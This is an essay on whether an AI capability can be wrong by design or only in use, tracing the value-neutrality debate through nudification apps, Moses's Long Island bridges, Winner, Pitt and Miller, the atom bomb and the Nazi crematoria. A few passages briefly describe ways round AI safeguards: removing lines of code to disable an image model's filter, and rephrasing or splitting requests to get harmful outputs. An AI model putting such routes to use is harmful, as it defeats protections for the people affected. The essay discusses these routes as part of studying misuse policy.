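# Can an AI capability be wrong by design, or only wrong in use?

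## What it would mean for a capability to be wrong by design

An AI capability is something an AI system can do, such as writing code, recognising a face or producing a realistic image of an event that never took place. When a capability leads to harm, lawmakers and developers can try to stop the capability from being developed or distributed, or they can allow it and act against its harmful uses. The choice depends partly on an older dispute in the philosophy of technology about whether a manufactured thing can be morally objectionable in itself, or whether moral judgement applies only to people and what they do with things.

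DeepNude was an app for removing the clothes from people in photographs. A general image model turns written descriptions into pictures of almost anything, including fake nudes of real people unless its developer takes precautions. The harm to the person depicted may be the same in both cases, but Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, recommend treating the two differently. They count DeepNude among the capabilities that "we simply should prefer not to exist", whereas for general image models they favour measures such as invisible watermarks, which help platforms detect generated pictures. European Union legislators drew a similar line in May 2026. They agreed to ban the sale of systems for the purpose of making such images, as well as systems without reasonable safety measures against them, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on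 ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). The ban began to apply on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

### Capability, system and use

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks or functions that something can perform, and how competently, in specific conditions. Capabilities therefore come in degrees. A model that produces a convincing fake one time in fifty is less capable of it than one that succeeds every time, and the capability exists whether or not anyone asks for the fake. Developers do not always choose the capabilities they create, because some emerge unexpectedly during training, when a model learns from data.

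The same glossary defines a model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generation. A system combines one or more models with other parts that make them practical to use, such as a chat window or a filter that blocks certain requests. A system's capabilities may differ from those of the model inside it. Early versions of the image model Stable Diffusion came with a safety filter, but Anderljung and Hazell point out that a user could disable it by removing a few lines of code.

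Use is what a person does with a system, for some purpose and in some setting. Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes, which excludes accidents and incompetence. They admit that "harmful" is a contested and political word, and they try to limit themselves to cases that large parts of society would condemn.

It also matters how many things a system does. Judging a single-purpose system is nearly the same as judging its one function. A general-purpose model has many capabilities besides the objectionable one, and a developer may not be able to remove that one without affecting the others.

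### The value-neutrality thesis

The value-neutrality thesis holds that artifacts, the things people make to perform a function, contain no values, so only people and their uses of things are open to moral judgement. Miller rejects the thesis in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* but illustrates it with a knife, which one person may use to murder an innocent person and another to peel an orange for someone starving. On the thesis, the knife is a mere instrument in both cases. People apply the same reasoning to software. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, quotes the mathematician Hannah Fry's claim that "no object or algorithm is ever either good or evil in itself". Her example is GPS, which by her account began as a means of launching nuclear missiles and now helps people deliver pizzas.

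Heyndels explains that most philosophers argue about the neutrality thesis as a claim about necessity, namely that artifacts *cannot* embody moral values. A single possible counterexample would refute it. This makes the thesis hard to defend for proponents such as Joseph Pitt, and easy to refute for critics such as Langdon Winner, whose 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" is the best-known attack on neutrality. But a counterexample would show only that some artifact can embody values. The knife may still be neutral, and the critic still has to show which other things carry values and whether those values are bad.

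The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* gives the main reason most philosophers of technology find neutrality hard to maintain. Artifacts have functions by definition, and a thing with a function serves some goals well and others badly or not at all.

Someone who accepts the neutrality thesis can still support a ban on undressing apps because people will harm others with them. They can also blame the developers, since building an app is something people do. They only have to deny that the app itself deserves blame.

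### Three senses of "wrong by design"

People who call a technology wrong by design may be making any of three complaints, and each calls for different evidence.

One complaint is **wrongful purpose**, meaning that somebody built the capability in order to do wrong. The design can be evidence of this. Miller proposes that an artifact embodies a value if its function is value-laden, performing that function effectively requires certain physical features, and those features have no other reasonable justification. An app that only turns photographs of people into undressed versions meets this test fairly easily. A general image model's ability to depict bare skin does not, since painters and medical illustrators have reasons to want it.

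But purpose is an imperfect guide. Heyndels distinguishes the function a thing's original designer intended from the functions later users give it. By most accounts, Alfred Nobel did not intend dynamite for killing people, but people have used it for that. The spikes on some city benches, by contrast, were designed from the start to keep homeless people from sleeping there. And if Fry is right about GPS, a thing can also outgrow a violent origin.

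Another complaint is about **unavoidable wrong**, where nobody can operate the technology without committing a wrong or setting up an unjust arrangement of power. The makers' motives are irrelevant to this complaint. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Winner argued that some technologies require certain social and political relations or are strongly compatible with them. Railways, for example, seem to require a fairly authoritative management structure. Anyone who makes this complaint has to show that the arrangement is unjust and that the technology itself requires it, rather than that the organisations running it are used to working that way. A railway may well need managers who give orders, but few people would call that unjust. "Strongly compatible" is also much weaker than "require", because someone could still run the same technology differently.

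It is less obvious that undressing apps are wrong in this way, because an adult could run one on a picture of themselves. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reproduces the wording of the EU ban, which makes an exception for this case by prohibiting such images of adults only when they are made without the person's explicit consent. So an app can have a wrongful purpose even though some conceivable uses of it wrong nobody.

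The remaining complaint is about **expected misuse**: the thing has legitimate uses, but the people who will really have it are likely to use it wrongly. Anderljung and Hazell supply a way of estimating whether this justifies a given restriction. They multiply four ratios:

(number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use) × (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on the misuses caught ÷ average effect on the uses caught)

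The result is the harm that the restriction prevents, divided by the benefit that it destroys. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has one misuse for every hundred legitimate uses, and that a misuse does fifty times as much harm as a legitimate use does good. The first two ratios then multiply to 0.5. If a filter completely blocks 80% of the misuses and 4% of the legitimate uses, the other two multiply to 20. The total is 10, so the filter prevents ten times as much harm as it destroys benefit. A total ban on the same model stops every use, so the last two ratios are both 1 and the total stays at 0.5, which means the ban does twice as much damage as it prevents. By this arithmetic, a total ban makes sense only where the harm from misuse outweighs the benefit from legitimate use, which is how Anderljung and Hazell argue against DeepNude. The formula leaves out some drawbacks of restrictions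 that they mention elsewhere, such as expense and the loss of privacy and freedom.

Almost everything in the formula is a fact about users: how many there are, what they want and how much damage they do. The answer may change if a developer gives the same model to a few vetted researchers instead of the public. A complaint about expected misuse is therefore close to a judgement about use. The main differences are that it comes before any particular use and applies to the people who build or sell the model.

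Miller considers expected misuse a weaker reason against building something than a bad value in the thing itself. If only uses count, engineers have to weigh the good uses against the bad ones, and people can always think of some good use for even the most evil practice. Miller seems right that expected misuse has to be weighed in this way, but where the possible harm is very large, it may still be enough reason not to build the thing.

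### Would it still be wrong if it worked perfectly?

We can sort these complaints by asking whether the system would still be objectionable if it worked perfectly. If it would, the objection is principled. A contingent objection lapses if the system improves or its circumstances change.

Miller describes a camera that followed a white woman's face as she moved but failed to follow a black man's. The complaint that the camera works badly for black people is contingent, because repairing the camera would resolve it. An objection to cameras following people's faces at all is principled, and for someone who holds it, the repair would make matters worse by tracking more people. Slavery is his example of a practice that people condemn on principle. Nobody who judges it properly weighs the economic growth and lower prices it may produce against the loss of dignity and freedom.

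The word "perfectly" in this question is ambiguous. If a perfect system is one that nobody misuses, every objection about misuse disappears by definition. It is more useful to call a system perfect if it performs its function without error while the people around it stay as they are. A perfect undressing app in this sense produces more convincing fakes, which makes the objection to it stronger. Objections about expected misuse may also survive technical improvement, but they remain contingent because better control over who has the system could still resolve them. Objections based on a wrongful purpose or an unavoidable wrong are usually principled.

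An objection to a capability can be serious even if it depends on facts that could change. It can justify a ban for as long as those facts hold, but whoever imposes the ban has a reason to recheck them.

### Where a restriction can act

Restrictions can act at six points between the first plan for a system and somebody's use of it.

1. The decision to build. A company can drop a project, and a legislature can forbid one. Governments can also limit the resources that a project needs, as the United States did in October 2022 when it restricted exports of AI chips to China.
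2. The training data. OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from the data for its image model DALL-E 2. Bengio and colleagues judge such filtering effective against some unwanted capabilities, but it is costly and prone to error at scale, and it seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.
3. The finished model. Developers can use "unlearning", a form of further training that is meant to suppress a harmful capability, although current methods are fragile and can damage other abilities. They can also train the model to refuse harmful requests, which leaves the underlying capability in place.
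4. Release. A developer can keep the model on its own servers and let customers send requests to it, or it can publish the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. People who have the weights can often strip out the safeguards.
5. The contract. Terms of service can forbid certain purposes, and a provider can check who its customers are and cut off those who break the terms.
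6. The single request. Filters can block a prompt or an output. Anderljung and Hazell doubt their precision: a filter might stop a question about the breast stroke and let through a request for a horse lying in "a puddle of red liquid".

A capability restriction stops somebody from building, training, keeping or selling a capability. Limits on projects and training data belong here, and so does unlearning. Contract terms and request filters are use restrictions, since they leave the capability in place and limit who may use it or for what. Refusal training belongs with them for the same reason. Release is harder to classify, because a model that stays on a company's servers keeps its full capability for the company and only part of it for everyone else. (Anderljung and Hazell use "capability restrictions" more broadly, to include limits on access and filters on outputs.)

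Early restrictions tend to be blunt. Somebody who asks how to break into a network may be a criminal or the person responsible for securing it, and a developer choosing training data cannot know which. Later restrictions can consider more context but are easier to get around. Bengio and colleagues report that users can sometimes obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, and that one project collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

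### Why this is a question about alignment

Bengio and colleagues define alignment as an AI system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Alignment in this sense concerns only what a system does with the capabilities it already has. A developer who leaves a dangerous capability in a model and trains the model to refuse bad requests relies on alignment to prevent the harm. Keeping the capability out reduces that reliance, because no prompt can bring out an ability the model doesn't have, but it also gives up whatever good the ability would have done.

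The definition also leaves open whose intentions count, which may be those of the developer, the user, a particular community or society as a whole. An undressing app that produces exactly the picture its user asked for is well aligned with that user and the company that built it, but not with the wishes of the person in the photograph. Making the app follow its user's instructions more closely would not help her.

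## Low bridges on Long Island: whether a design can carry values

Winner (1980) argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* that the design of a device can settle a question about power or privilege that people would otherwise have had to settle through politics. He also argued that a few technologies, such as the atom bomb, require a particular arrangement of power however people design them. His leading example of the first claim, some low bridges on Long Island, is the best-known attempt to find a value in a manufactured thing, and much of the later debate about neutrality has been about those bridges.

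### The bridges and the tomato harvester

Robert Moses built roads, parks and bridges in and around New York from the 1920s to the 1970s. About two hundred overpasses cross his Long Island parkways, the landscaped roads from the city towards the sea, and many are unusually low. According to Winner, Moses chose the height to keep buses off the parkways. This made it hard for poor and black New Yorkers, who mostly relied on public transport, to reach Jones Beach, his public park, while white families with cars could drive there. If Winner is right, the low bridges let Moses restrict their access without having to defend a rule in public.

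Winner's example of the tomato harvester involves harm that nobody intended. Researchers at the University of California worked from the late 1940s on a machine that cuts tomato plants from the ground in one pass and shakes the fruit loose. By Winner's figures, it saved about $5 to $7 a ton compared with picking by hand, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so it suited only very large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while the tonnage rose. By the late 1970s, mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. The machine may not have caused all of these changes, since growers also lost a supply of Mexican contract workers when the United States ended its bracero programme in 1964.

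Winner argues that research, invention and profit had reinforced one another for so long that large growers were bound to benefit from whatever came next. He does not accuse the researchers of plotting against farmworkers. Lawyers for a group of farmworkers sued the university for spending public money on such machines. The university replied that accepting their argument would mean giving up all research with any potential practical application.

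Winner distinguishes two kinds of choice about a technology. The first is whether a community develops and adopts it at all. The second is what features it should have once people have decided to go ahead. A power company with permission for a new line, for example, still has to choose the route and the design of the towers. The bridges illustrate the choice of features, because a parkway with taller overpasses would still have been a parkway. The harvester is mostly a case of adoption, although a smaller and cheaper machine might have done less damage to small farms. He thinks people have the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, before investment and habit make the early choices hard to change.

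People can adopt a technology with hostile intent, as well as design hostile features into it. In the 1880s the owners of the McCormick reaper factory in Chicago installed moulding machines that, according to Winner, made worse castings at a higher cost. The machines allowed them to replace the skilled men who had organised the local union. The owners abandoned the machines after three years, by which time the union was gone.

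### What the record shows about Moses

The evidence about Moses's intention is thin. Winner took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography, *The Power Broker*. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced Caro's account to two conversations and found no earlier source. Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, told Caro that Moses had instructed him to build the bridges too low for buses. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, told Caro that he had once measured a clearance of eleven feet at the kerb, and he inferred the motive from that height. Both men were talking decades after the bridges were built.

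He also found that American parkways generally excluded buses, trucks and other commercial vehicles. The practice went back to nineteenth-century park roads, which were open to light carriages but closed to heavy wagons. The one exception he knew of was the road from Washington to Mount Vernon, where bus companies won access after a long fight. American engineers told Joerges that the bridges were low because tall vehicles weren't allowed on the road and higher bridges would have cost much more. Joerges adds that Moses carefully fitted each bridge to its surroundings as part of a designed landscape.

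The parkways were also not the only way to the sea, since Long Island already had a railway and a fairly dense network of ordinary roads. Joerges thinks there were many reasons why few black visitors went to Jones Beach. In 1951 Moses wrote that low-income families were going to overcrowded Coney Island instead because of an 80-cent one-way fare. This does not show that Moses was on the side of the poor. He had vetoed a branch railway to Jones Beach, and Joerges calls him an "undemocratic scoundrel".

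Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper replied to Joerges in the same issue of *Social Studies of Science*. They printed a bus timetable, which they had considered publishing on its own as a refutation of Winner. But they did not think anyone could settle the matter. They regarded the story as an urban legend that people will keep retelling regardless of the evidence, and warned against supposing that historians had "definitively established Moses' true intentions". Joerges (1999), in *Scams Cannot be Busted*, answered that his case had never depended on those intentions. He doubted Winner's general claims about technical things, whatever the truth about these bridges.

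Caro's claim, as quoted in *Robert Moses and the saga of the racist parkway bridges*, was that buses had to take local roads, which made the trips discouraging. He did not say that no bus could reach the beach, so a timetable showing bus service there does not by itself refute him.

Later measurements somewhat support Caro. Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell University, compared 20 of the original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the period, according to Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News*. The Southern State bridges were substantially lower. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* gives their average eastbound clearance as 107.6 inches, just under nine feet, with four bridges below eight feet. But Campanella stresses that the ban on buses was part of the parkway ideal and had nothing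 to do with race.

The ban explains why Moses could build low, but not why he built lower than others under the same ban. Cost or taste might explain the difference, so the measurements make Shapiro's story more believable without proving it. It is also unclear why Moses would use low bridges to keep buses out if the rules already did. Shapiro's answer, in Caro's book, was that legislators could change a rule after Moses was gone, but a bridge would be much harder to change.

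### Pitt's demand to see the value

Even if Shapiro was right, there is still the question of what it means to say that the bridges "embody" politics. The French sociologist Bruno Latour raises it in Domus' *Bruno Latour* (2022), though he accepts that the bridges are so low that trucks and buses still hit them. Joerges would attribute their power to the rules and the people that authorise some users and exclude others. But the low clearance is a separate obstacle from the rules, because buses would still have hit the bridges if the parkway authorities had invited them in.

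Joseph Pitt, an American philosopher, doubts that talk of values in bridges means anything at all. Miller reconstructs the argument that Pitt gave in 2014 as follows:

1. An artifact contains values in a non-trivial sense only if people can identify those values empirically from the artifact.
2. People cannot identify values empirically from artifacts.
3. Therefore artifacts either contain no values or contain them only in a trivial sense.

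To support the second premise, Pitt imagines looking at the plans for one of Moses's overpasses and asking someone to point to the value. They might point to the arrow that marks the clearance, but that is one number among many, and Pitt asks why the height of the bridge should be a human value when the depth of the roadbed is not. The finished bridge doesn't help either, because it consists of bricks and stones, and nobody can say what colour the value is or how much it weighs.

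Pitt adds that people disagree about what a thing stands for. The football stadium at Virginia Tech may mean prestige to the university's president and a step towards a professional career to a player. A design can also fail to do what its designer intended. If manufacturers had responded to Moses by selling lower buses, black New Yorkers could have taken the bus to the beach.

Miller rejects both premises. He thinks the first confuses whether a value is present with whether anyone can detect it. A blind woman may value excellence in archery without being able to recognise an excellent archer, but the archer is still excellent. A value in a design may even be more effective when people overlook it.

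Part of the disagreement is about what a value is. Pitt defines it as an endorsement of some state of affairs that motivates people to act, and a bridge cannot endorse anything. Miller prefers to define a value as anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others. Heyndels agrees that Pitt's definition begs the question, but he points out that this is a problem only for the second premise, not the first. If values were endorsements, nobody could find them in a bridge, which is what the second premise asserts. Heyndels also objects, more simply, that Pitt confuses the act of endorsing with the thing endorsed, such as fairness.

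Miller disputes the second premise, arguing that people identify values in artifacts fairly often. For example, the design documents for a computer game that teaches girls to program listed autonomy and gender equity as its guiding values. Where no such document exists, an investigator can ask what reason there could be for a feature, as Winner did when he wondered why the overpasses were so low. Pitt might object that this is reasoning, not observation. Miller answers that scientific observation needs reasoning too, since without theory, J. J. Thomson's discovery of the electron would be little more than a report about water drops near charged plates.

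Miller compares the stadium to a five-dollar bill, which is money because people share a belief that it is, and remains money even if one person disagrees. The physical object also limits what people can plausibly read into it, so a dozen shabby bleachers would not have expressed the same regard for football. He treats the lower buses as a warning that consequences are fallible evidence, and leaves open whether a thing can embody a value while promoting its opposite.

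Another objection is that it is trivial to say a design carries values. Engineers may have to choose between a safer and a cheaper way to cast a concrete ceiling, but in Pitt's view the ceiling reflects their values only in the sense that every human decision does. Miller replies that built things last a long time. New York's subway could have been made accessible to people with disabilities when it was built, but doing so now would mean digging much of it up. In 2016 the United States still controlled its nuclear arsenal with 1970s computers that used eight-inch floppy disks.

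This is a good reason to argue about a design early, as Winner advised, but it is weaker proof that the value is in the object. Old treaties and wills also bind people who had no say in them, and Pitt could say that a bridge only prolongs the effects of somebody's decision.

### Miller's principle applied to the bridges

Miller calls his test for embodied values the Values-Principle. An artifact passes if it has a value-laden function, the function needs certain physical features, and there is "no other reasonable justification" for those features. An undressing app passes fairly easily. Miller intends the test as a sufficient condition for embodying values, not a necessary one. The camera that failed to follow a black man's face does not pass, although he thinks it may also reveal its makers' values.

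Miller takes no side in the historical dispute and assumes Winner's version for the sake of argument. On that version, keeping poor and black people away from a beach is plainly a value-laden function, and a bridge has to be low to stop a bus. The third condition is harder to meet because it concerns the reasons that exist for a feature, not the designer's own reason. If economy or appearance would reasonably justify a nine-foot clearance on a road without buses, the bridges fail the test even if Moses was acting out of racism. A designer with bad motives can therefore escape the principle by choosing a feature that also has a respectable use. Campanella's comparison bears on whether the low clearance was justified, since it suggests that builders of similar roads saw no need to go so low.

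If the engineers are right, the bridges never had the function of excluding anyone, and their clearance was low for ordinary reasons. The principle then gives no grounds for calling them racist. But it does not show that they are neutral either, because it states only a sufficient condition for embodying values, and the bridges may embody values in some other way. Critics might also object to the road rather than the bridges, since a parkway reserved for private cars favours people who own cars, however high the bridges are.

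### Designed properties, affordances and functions

Philosophers who reject the view that technology is neutral disagree about how a technology comes to carry values. Their disagreement matters most when people stop using the technology as its designer planned.

Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes argue that an artifact embodies a value if its designed properties can contribute to that value because the designers made it to do so. Their example is a sea dike, whose function of protecting people from flooding is hardly distinguishable from the value of safety. A kitchen knife may help to keep somebody healthy by cutting bread, but it doesn't embody health, because it wasn't made for that.

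If villagers use the dike only as a cycle path, it still embodies safety as long as it could hold back the sea. Likewise, a kitchen knife does not embody murder because someone uses it to kill. On this account, designers are therefore not to blame for what strangers do with their work, but a well-meant design also cannot embody a harm that nobody intended.

Michael Klenk raises two objections to this account, which Tollon (2021) shares in *Artifacts and affordances*. The first is that intentions are hard to know. A designer may choose wood because it is cheap, local or pleasant to touch, and the finished object does not show which. The long argument over Moses suggests that this difficulty is real. Klenk adds that if a manufacturer copied a prototype exactly but with different aims, two identical objects would embody different values. The second objection is that, on this account, an object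 can lose its value by ceasing to work but cannot acquire a new one, even though people adapt things to new purposes all the time, for example by using portable cassette players to listen to religious sermons.

Klenk instead locates the value in an artifact's **affordances**, the actions it makes likelier for people in given circumstances, so we don't need to know what Moses was thinking. Affordances depend on the people as well as the artifact. A nine-foot bridge is no obstacle to a family with a car, and it matters less to everybody once most families have one. When users depart from the plan, an artifact's affordances may change, and the value it embodies changes with them.

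The drawback is that every object has many affordances. People can shelter from the rain under a parkway bridge or paint slogans on it. Tollon accepts the general approach but finds Klenk's version insufficient. He argues that we should understand affordances by whether they are meaningful, and grade them by their force. Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?*, describe a similar scale by Jenny Davis, on which artifacts may, among other things, demand, encourage, discourage or refuse an action. A low bridge allows a small vehicle to pass and refuses a bus. An armrest in the middle of a bench refuses only one use, lying down.

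On the affordance account, the value a design carries depends on circumstances that may change, so most complaints about it hold only while those circumstances last. That is awkward for anyone who wants to call a design permanently wrong, though the account may well be accurate about bridges.

Heyndels uses function and intention to give a different answer to Pitt's question about the blueprint. Pitt describes the overpass in purely physical terms, as numbers and bricks. That description omits the bridge's function as well as any values, yet the bridge clearly has a function. People intentionally make artifacts to do something, so an adequate description has to include what they are for. Heyndels argues that biologists and social scientists identify functions empirically without any mystery, and that values can be identified through functions in the same way.

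On his account, a thing can take on values from harmful functions that nobody intended as well as from intended ones. Users who depart from the plan can therefore add to the values it embodies without erasing those the designer put there. The account needs a way to tell a function from a side effect. The tomato harvester destroyed jobs, but it sounds odd to say that this was what it was for.

The three accounts give different answers about Winner's two cases:

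| Where the value lies | Low bridges, if Moses meant to stop buses | Low bridges, if he did not | Tomato harvester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed properties | They embody exclusion for as long as they can stop buses | They do not embody exclusion | It does not embody the harm to small growers and workers |
| Affordances | They embody exclusion as far as they make the trip harder for people without cars | The same answer, since intention is irrelevant | It embodies an advantage for large growers while conditions favour them |
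| Function and intention | They embody exclusion through their intended function | They do so only if stopping buses counts as a harmful unintended function | It embodies the harm only if displacing people counts as a function |

### Changing what an option costs

In a 2014 article, David Morrow argues against the neutrality thesis without looking for a value in the object. He restates the thesis, roughly, as the claim that a new technology can do more harm than good only if its users have preferences that deserve condemnation, and he uses a simple economic model to show that this is false. A technology changes the benefits and drawbacks of people's options, and people with ordinary preferences may respond in ways that leave everyone worse off. It can make refusing to cooperate more rewarding, or bring a benefit closer while the drawbacks stay in the future, where people tend to discount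 them too heavily.

The harvester fits the first pattern quite well, although Morrow does not apply the pattern to it. If the saving of $5 to $7 a ton does not already include the purchase price, a $50,000 machine pays for itself after roughly 7,000 to 10,000 tons, which a large farm reaches much sooner than a small one. Growers need not wish the pickers any harm to buy one. Every grower might prefer a county with many farms and steady work for pickers, but a grower who holds back while the others mechanise has higher costs than they do and still does not get that county.

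Pitt could accept all this and still deny that the harvester contains a value, because Morrow has changed what neutrality means. But Morrow's version may be more useful to people deciding whether to fund or permit a machine, because it focuses on incentives, which they can estimate. It also suggests remedies other than a ban, such as a tax on the machine or payments to displaced workers, which would change the costs again.

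### Winner in recent scholarship

*Arrangements of Power*, a 2026 collection on Winner's legacy edited by A. Fox and D. Cressman, opens with a chapter by Longo and Coeckelbergh. They argue that philosophers have read the 1980 essay too much in isolation from Winner's other work, and have taken from it a method of picking one artifact and tracing its direct effects on particular groups. Longo and Coeckelbergh call this the "ontic" level and want to add an "ontological" one, which concerns the conditions that make political life possible.

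They find the beginnings of this in Winner's later essay "Technologies as Forms of Life". Winner wrote that people pick up telephones and cars as tools but soon live in a world that would be hard to imagine without them. Longo and Coeckelbergh connect this with the philosopher Hannah Arendt's remark that a table both relates and separates the people who sit around it. On this reading, Moses's bridges stopped some vehicles and also helped to build a world in which segregation was part of a way of life. They could do so only because language and social relations had already divided people into black and white.

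This wider reading has an advantage over an account that looks only at Moses and his design. If Joerges is right, fares, car ownership and the parkway rules all helped decide who got to the beach, and the wider reading can consider them together with the bridges. But it is also much harder to test, because no measurement could show it to be wrong. The chapter also repeats the case of the racist bridges without discussing the dispute about whether Moses intended them to be racist.

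Longo and Coeckelbergh are more cautious about extending the example to software. Other writers have compared social media algorithms directly to Moses's bridges, because both admit some things and keep out others. But the bridges could discriminate consistently only because they didn't change. A feed algorithm keeps adjusting to what its users do, so its politics, if it has any, may change from month to month. Someone auditing a feed therefore has to keep measuring, whereas Koppelman could measure a bridge or two and guess the height of the rest. Longo and Coeckelbergh grant that platforms also have steadier parts, such as their moderation policies.

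## The atom bomb and the death camps: whether a thing can be wrong to build

Moses could have built taller bridges and still had his parkways. Winner's stronger claim is about technologies he calls inherently political, which nobody can adopt without also accepting a particular arrangement of power. If that arrangement is unjust, people can avoid the injustice only by doing without the technology, not by changing its design or using it with good intentions.

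### What a cotton mill requires

Winner takes his main example of this reasoning from *On Authority* (1872), an essay against the anarchists by Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator. Engels defined authority as the imposition of another person's will on one's own, and asked whether it would disappear if the workers owned the factories. He thought it would not, and gave the example of a cotton mill. Cotton goes through many operations before it becomes thread, the workers in every room have to keep pace with one steam engine, and somebody has to fix the hours and settle the questions that come up during the day. Engels made the same argument about railways and ships at sea.

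Engels's conclusion is less harsh than it sounds because he defined authority so broadly. He counted even a majority vote by the workers on these questions as authority, since the minority would have to obey. A mill may therefore require people to follow a common decision without requiring an owner or a manager to make it. Winner also notes that Marx, in *Capital*, expected machinery to do away with the rigid division of labour. Marx and Engels were close collaborators, but they came to nearly opposite conclusions about the politics that the same industry needed.

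Winner distinguishes claims of this kind by their strength. Some writers hold that a technology *requires* certain social conditions, as Engels did about mills. The American writer Jerry Mander held that nobody could have nuclear power without a scientific, industrial and military elite in charge of it. Others hold only that a technology is *strongly compatible* with certain conditions. Advocates of solar power in the 1970s thought it suited a democratic society because people could build it in small units that a town or household could understand and manage, but they did not think it could work only in a democracy.

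The conditions can also be internal or external to the technical system. Engels was writing about relations inside the mill and treated their effect on the rest of society as a separate matter, while the solar advocates cared mostly about that effect. This matters for a ban because a strict hierarchy inside a power station is less worrying than one that spreads to the police and the courts. Winner's example of such spreading is plutonium. Russell Ayres, who studied the legal consequences of recycling plutonium as reactor fuel, expected the danger of theft to push governments towards covert surveillance, wiretaps and informers, and to weaken the checks that courts and legislatures place on government.

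Winner insists that "required" means practically necessary, not logically necessary. A car requires wheels in this sense because it can't be driven without them, even though the idea of a car without wheels isn't contradictory. Practical necessity depends on what people want from a system and what alternatives they have. Longo and Coeckelbergh point out that the conditions Winner has in mind are states of affairs that an observer can describe. Evidence can therefore count against a claim of necessity. For example, a mill that its workers ran successfully by vote would refute the claim that every mill needs a boss.

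The atom bomb is Winner's clearest case. He argues that because the bomb is so lethal, its owners have to keep it under a centralised, strictly hierarchical command, closed to anything that might make it unpredictable. This applies to democracies as much as dictatorships, and democracies also have to stop the bomb's style of command from spreading to the rest of political life.

He seems right about guarding and launching the bomb, at least if its owners want to prevent theft and unauthorised launches, as nearly everyone does. But his argument doesn't show who should be at the top of the hierarchy. A legislature could decide how many bombs a country has, and the law could require its consent before a first strike, while the officers below would still have to follow orders.

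Winner also worries about how people use arguments from necessity. In a society that depends on large technical systems, someone who appeals to liberty, justice or equality is likely to hear that this is "no way to run a railroad". The need to keep the system running then crowds out other moral reasons. A critic can argue that the country should not start recycling plutonium because it would require surveillance, but an official who already has a store of plutonium can use the same premise to argue that citizens must accept the surveillance. Winner expects the official's argument to become more persuasive once the plants are running, which is a reason to have the debate beforehand.

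Even if Winner is right about the bomb's chain of command, that doesn't make the bomb wrong to build. Fire brigades have strict chains of command too, and few people think them unjust. The main objection to the bomb is that it kills enormous numbers of people, which Winner's thesis about arrangements of power does not address.

### Furnaces and gas chambers

In *On the neutrality of technology* (2005), the American philosopher Eric Katz argued more directly that some things are evil. In a passage that Miller quotes at length, Katz argues that the makers of the Nazi death camps designed evil into the camps themselves, and he rejects the idea that the camps were neutral objects that people used in an evil way.

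Katz supports this with physical features of the camps, which Miller summarises. The furnaces had more muffles (the chambers that hold the bodies) than ordinary cremation furnaces, so that they could work faster. They had no ornament, and they mixed different people's ashes, because no family was going to bury them. The designers of the gas chambers tried to make the killing efficient and secret. According to an essay on Speer in The New Atlantis, the chambers had false hot-water taps to deceive the victims.

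The history of Topf & Sons, the Erfurt company that built many of the furnaces, supports Katz. The company made boilers, rubbish incinerators and cremation ovens for funeral homes. German rules from 1934 prohibited burning more than one body at a time or mixing the ashes, and the company at first complied, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Topf and Sons*. Its engineer Kurt Prüfer broke these rules in 1939 with a portable two-muffle oven. Later ovens had a rounded opening instead of the usual coffin-sized square one, so that the camps could burn several bodies together. For Auschwitz, the company designed ovens with eight muffles and ventilation to remove the poison gas from the underground chambers.

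In 1942 Prüfer's superior, Fritz Sander, designed a four-storey oven with a kind of conveyor belt, in which the burning bodies would set fire to the ones that followed. The Topf & Sons Place of Remembrance's *Topf & Sons as Partners of the SS* reproduces the letter in which he asked the owners to patent it. He wrote that people would have to regard such an oven "purely as a facility for extermination", without reverence or the separation of ashes. (The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum names Prüfer as the applicant for the patent, but Time also credits the design to Sander.)

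Historians had to infer Moses's purpose from the height of his bridges and from interviews decades later, but Sander wrote his down at the time. After the war Ernst-Wolfgang Topf, who owned the company with his brother, claimed that the Nazis had simply misused its products. That might be a fair defense of an oven sold to a funeral home. But Time reports that in November 1941 he promised the SS a new design for Auschwitz that would be more efficient even if the corpses were frozen. His fitters also went to Auschwitz to make sure the equipment worked.

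It is less clear that all of these objects pass Miller's test for embodied values, which requires that a feature have no other reasonable justification. A gas chamber disguised as a shower room passes. The furnaces are harder to judge, because a city in an epidemic might also want to burn many bodies quickly, and Topf's first delivery to Buchenwald did follow an outbreak of disease. One could reply that it makes no sense to judge a furnace separately from the gas chamber beside it. Miller agrees that a camp as a whole embodies evil values, but a neutralist could accept this and locate the evil in the camp's staff and procedures. That is why he and Katz defend the stronger claim that the bricks and iron themselves can embody evil. This claim seems more secure for the gas chambers than for all of the furnaces.

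Heyndels also counts the gas chambers as value-laden, because their makers intended them for genocide and the Nazis mostly used them for it. On his account, though, an object's value can change if most of its later uses are good. A gas chamber that a memorial preserves as evidence of the crime might then come to embody a different value. The people who built it would still be answerable for what they knew and intended at the time.

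### Speer's defence

Albert Speer was Hitler's chief architect and, from 1942, his armaments minister. Miller, following Katz, presents his defence at the Nuremberg trials as an appeal to neutrality, in which Speer claimed that he had dealt with the technical side of buildings and left the politics to others. The New Atlantis, however, reports that Speer accepted general responsibility for the regime's actions but denied knowing about the extermination of the Jews, and that many scholars now believe he was lying. The court sentenced him to twenty years in prison. As far as historians know, he did not design any death chambers himself.

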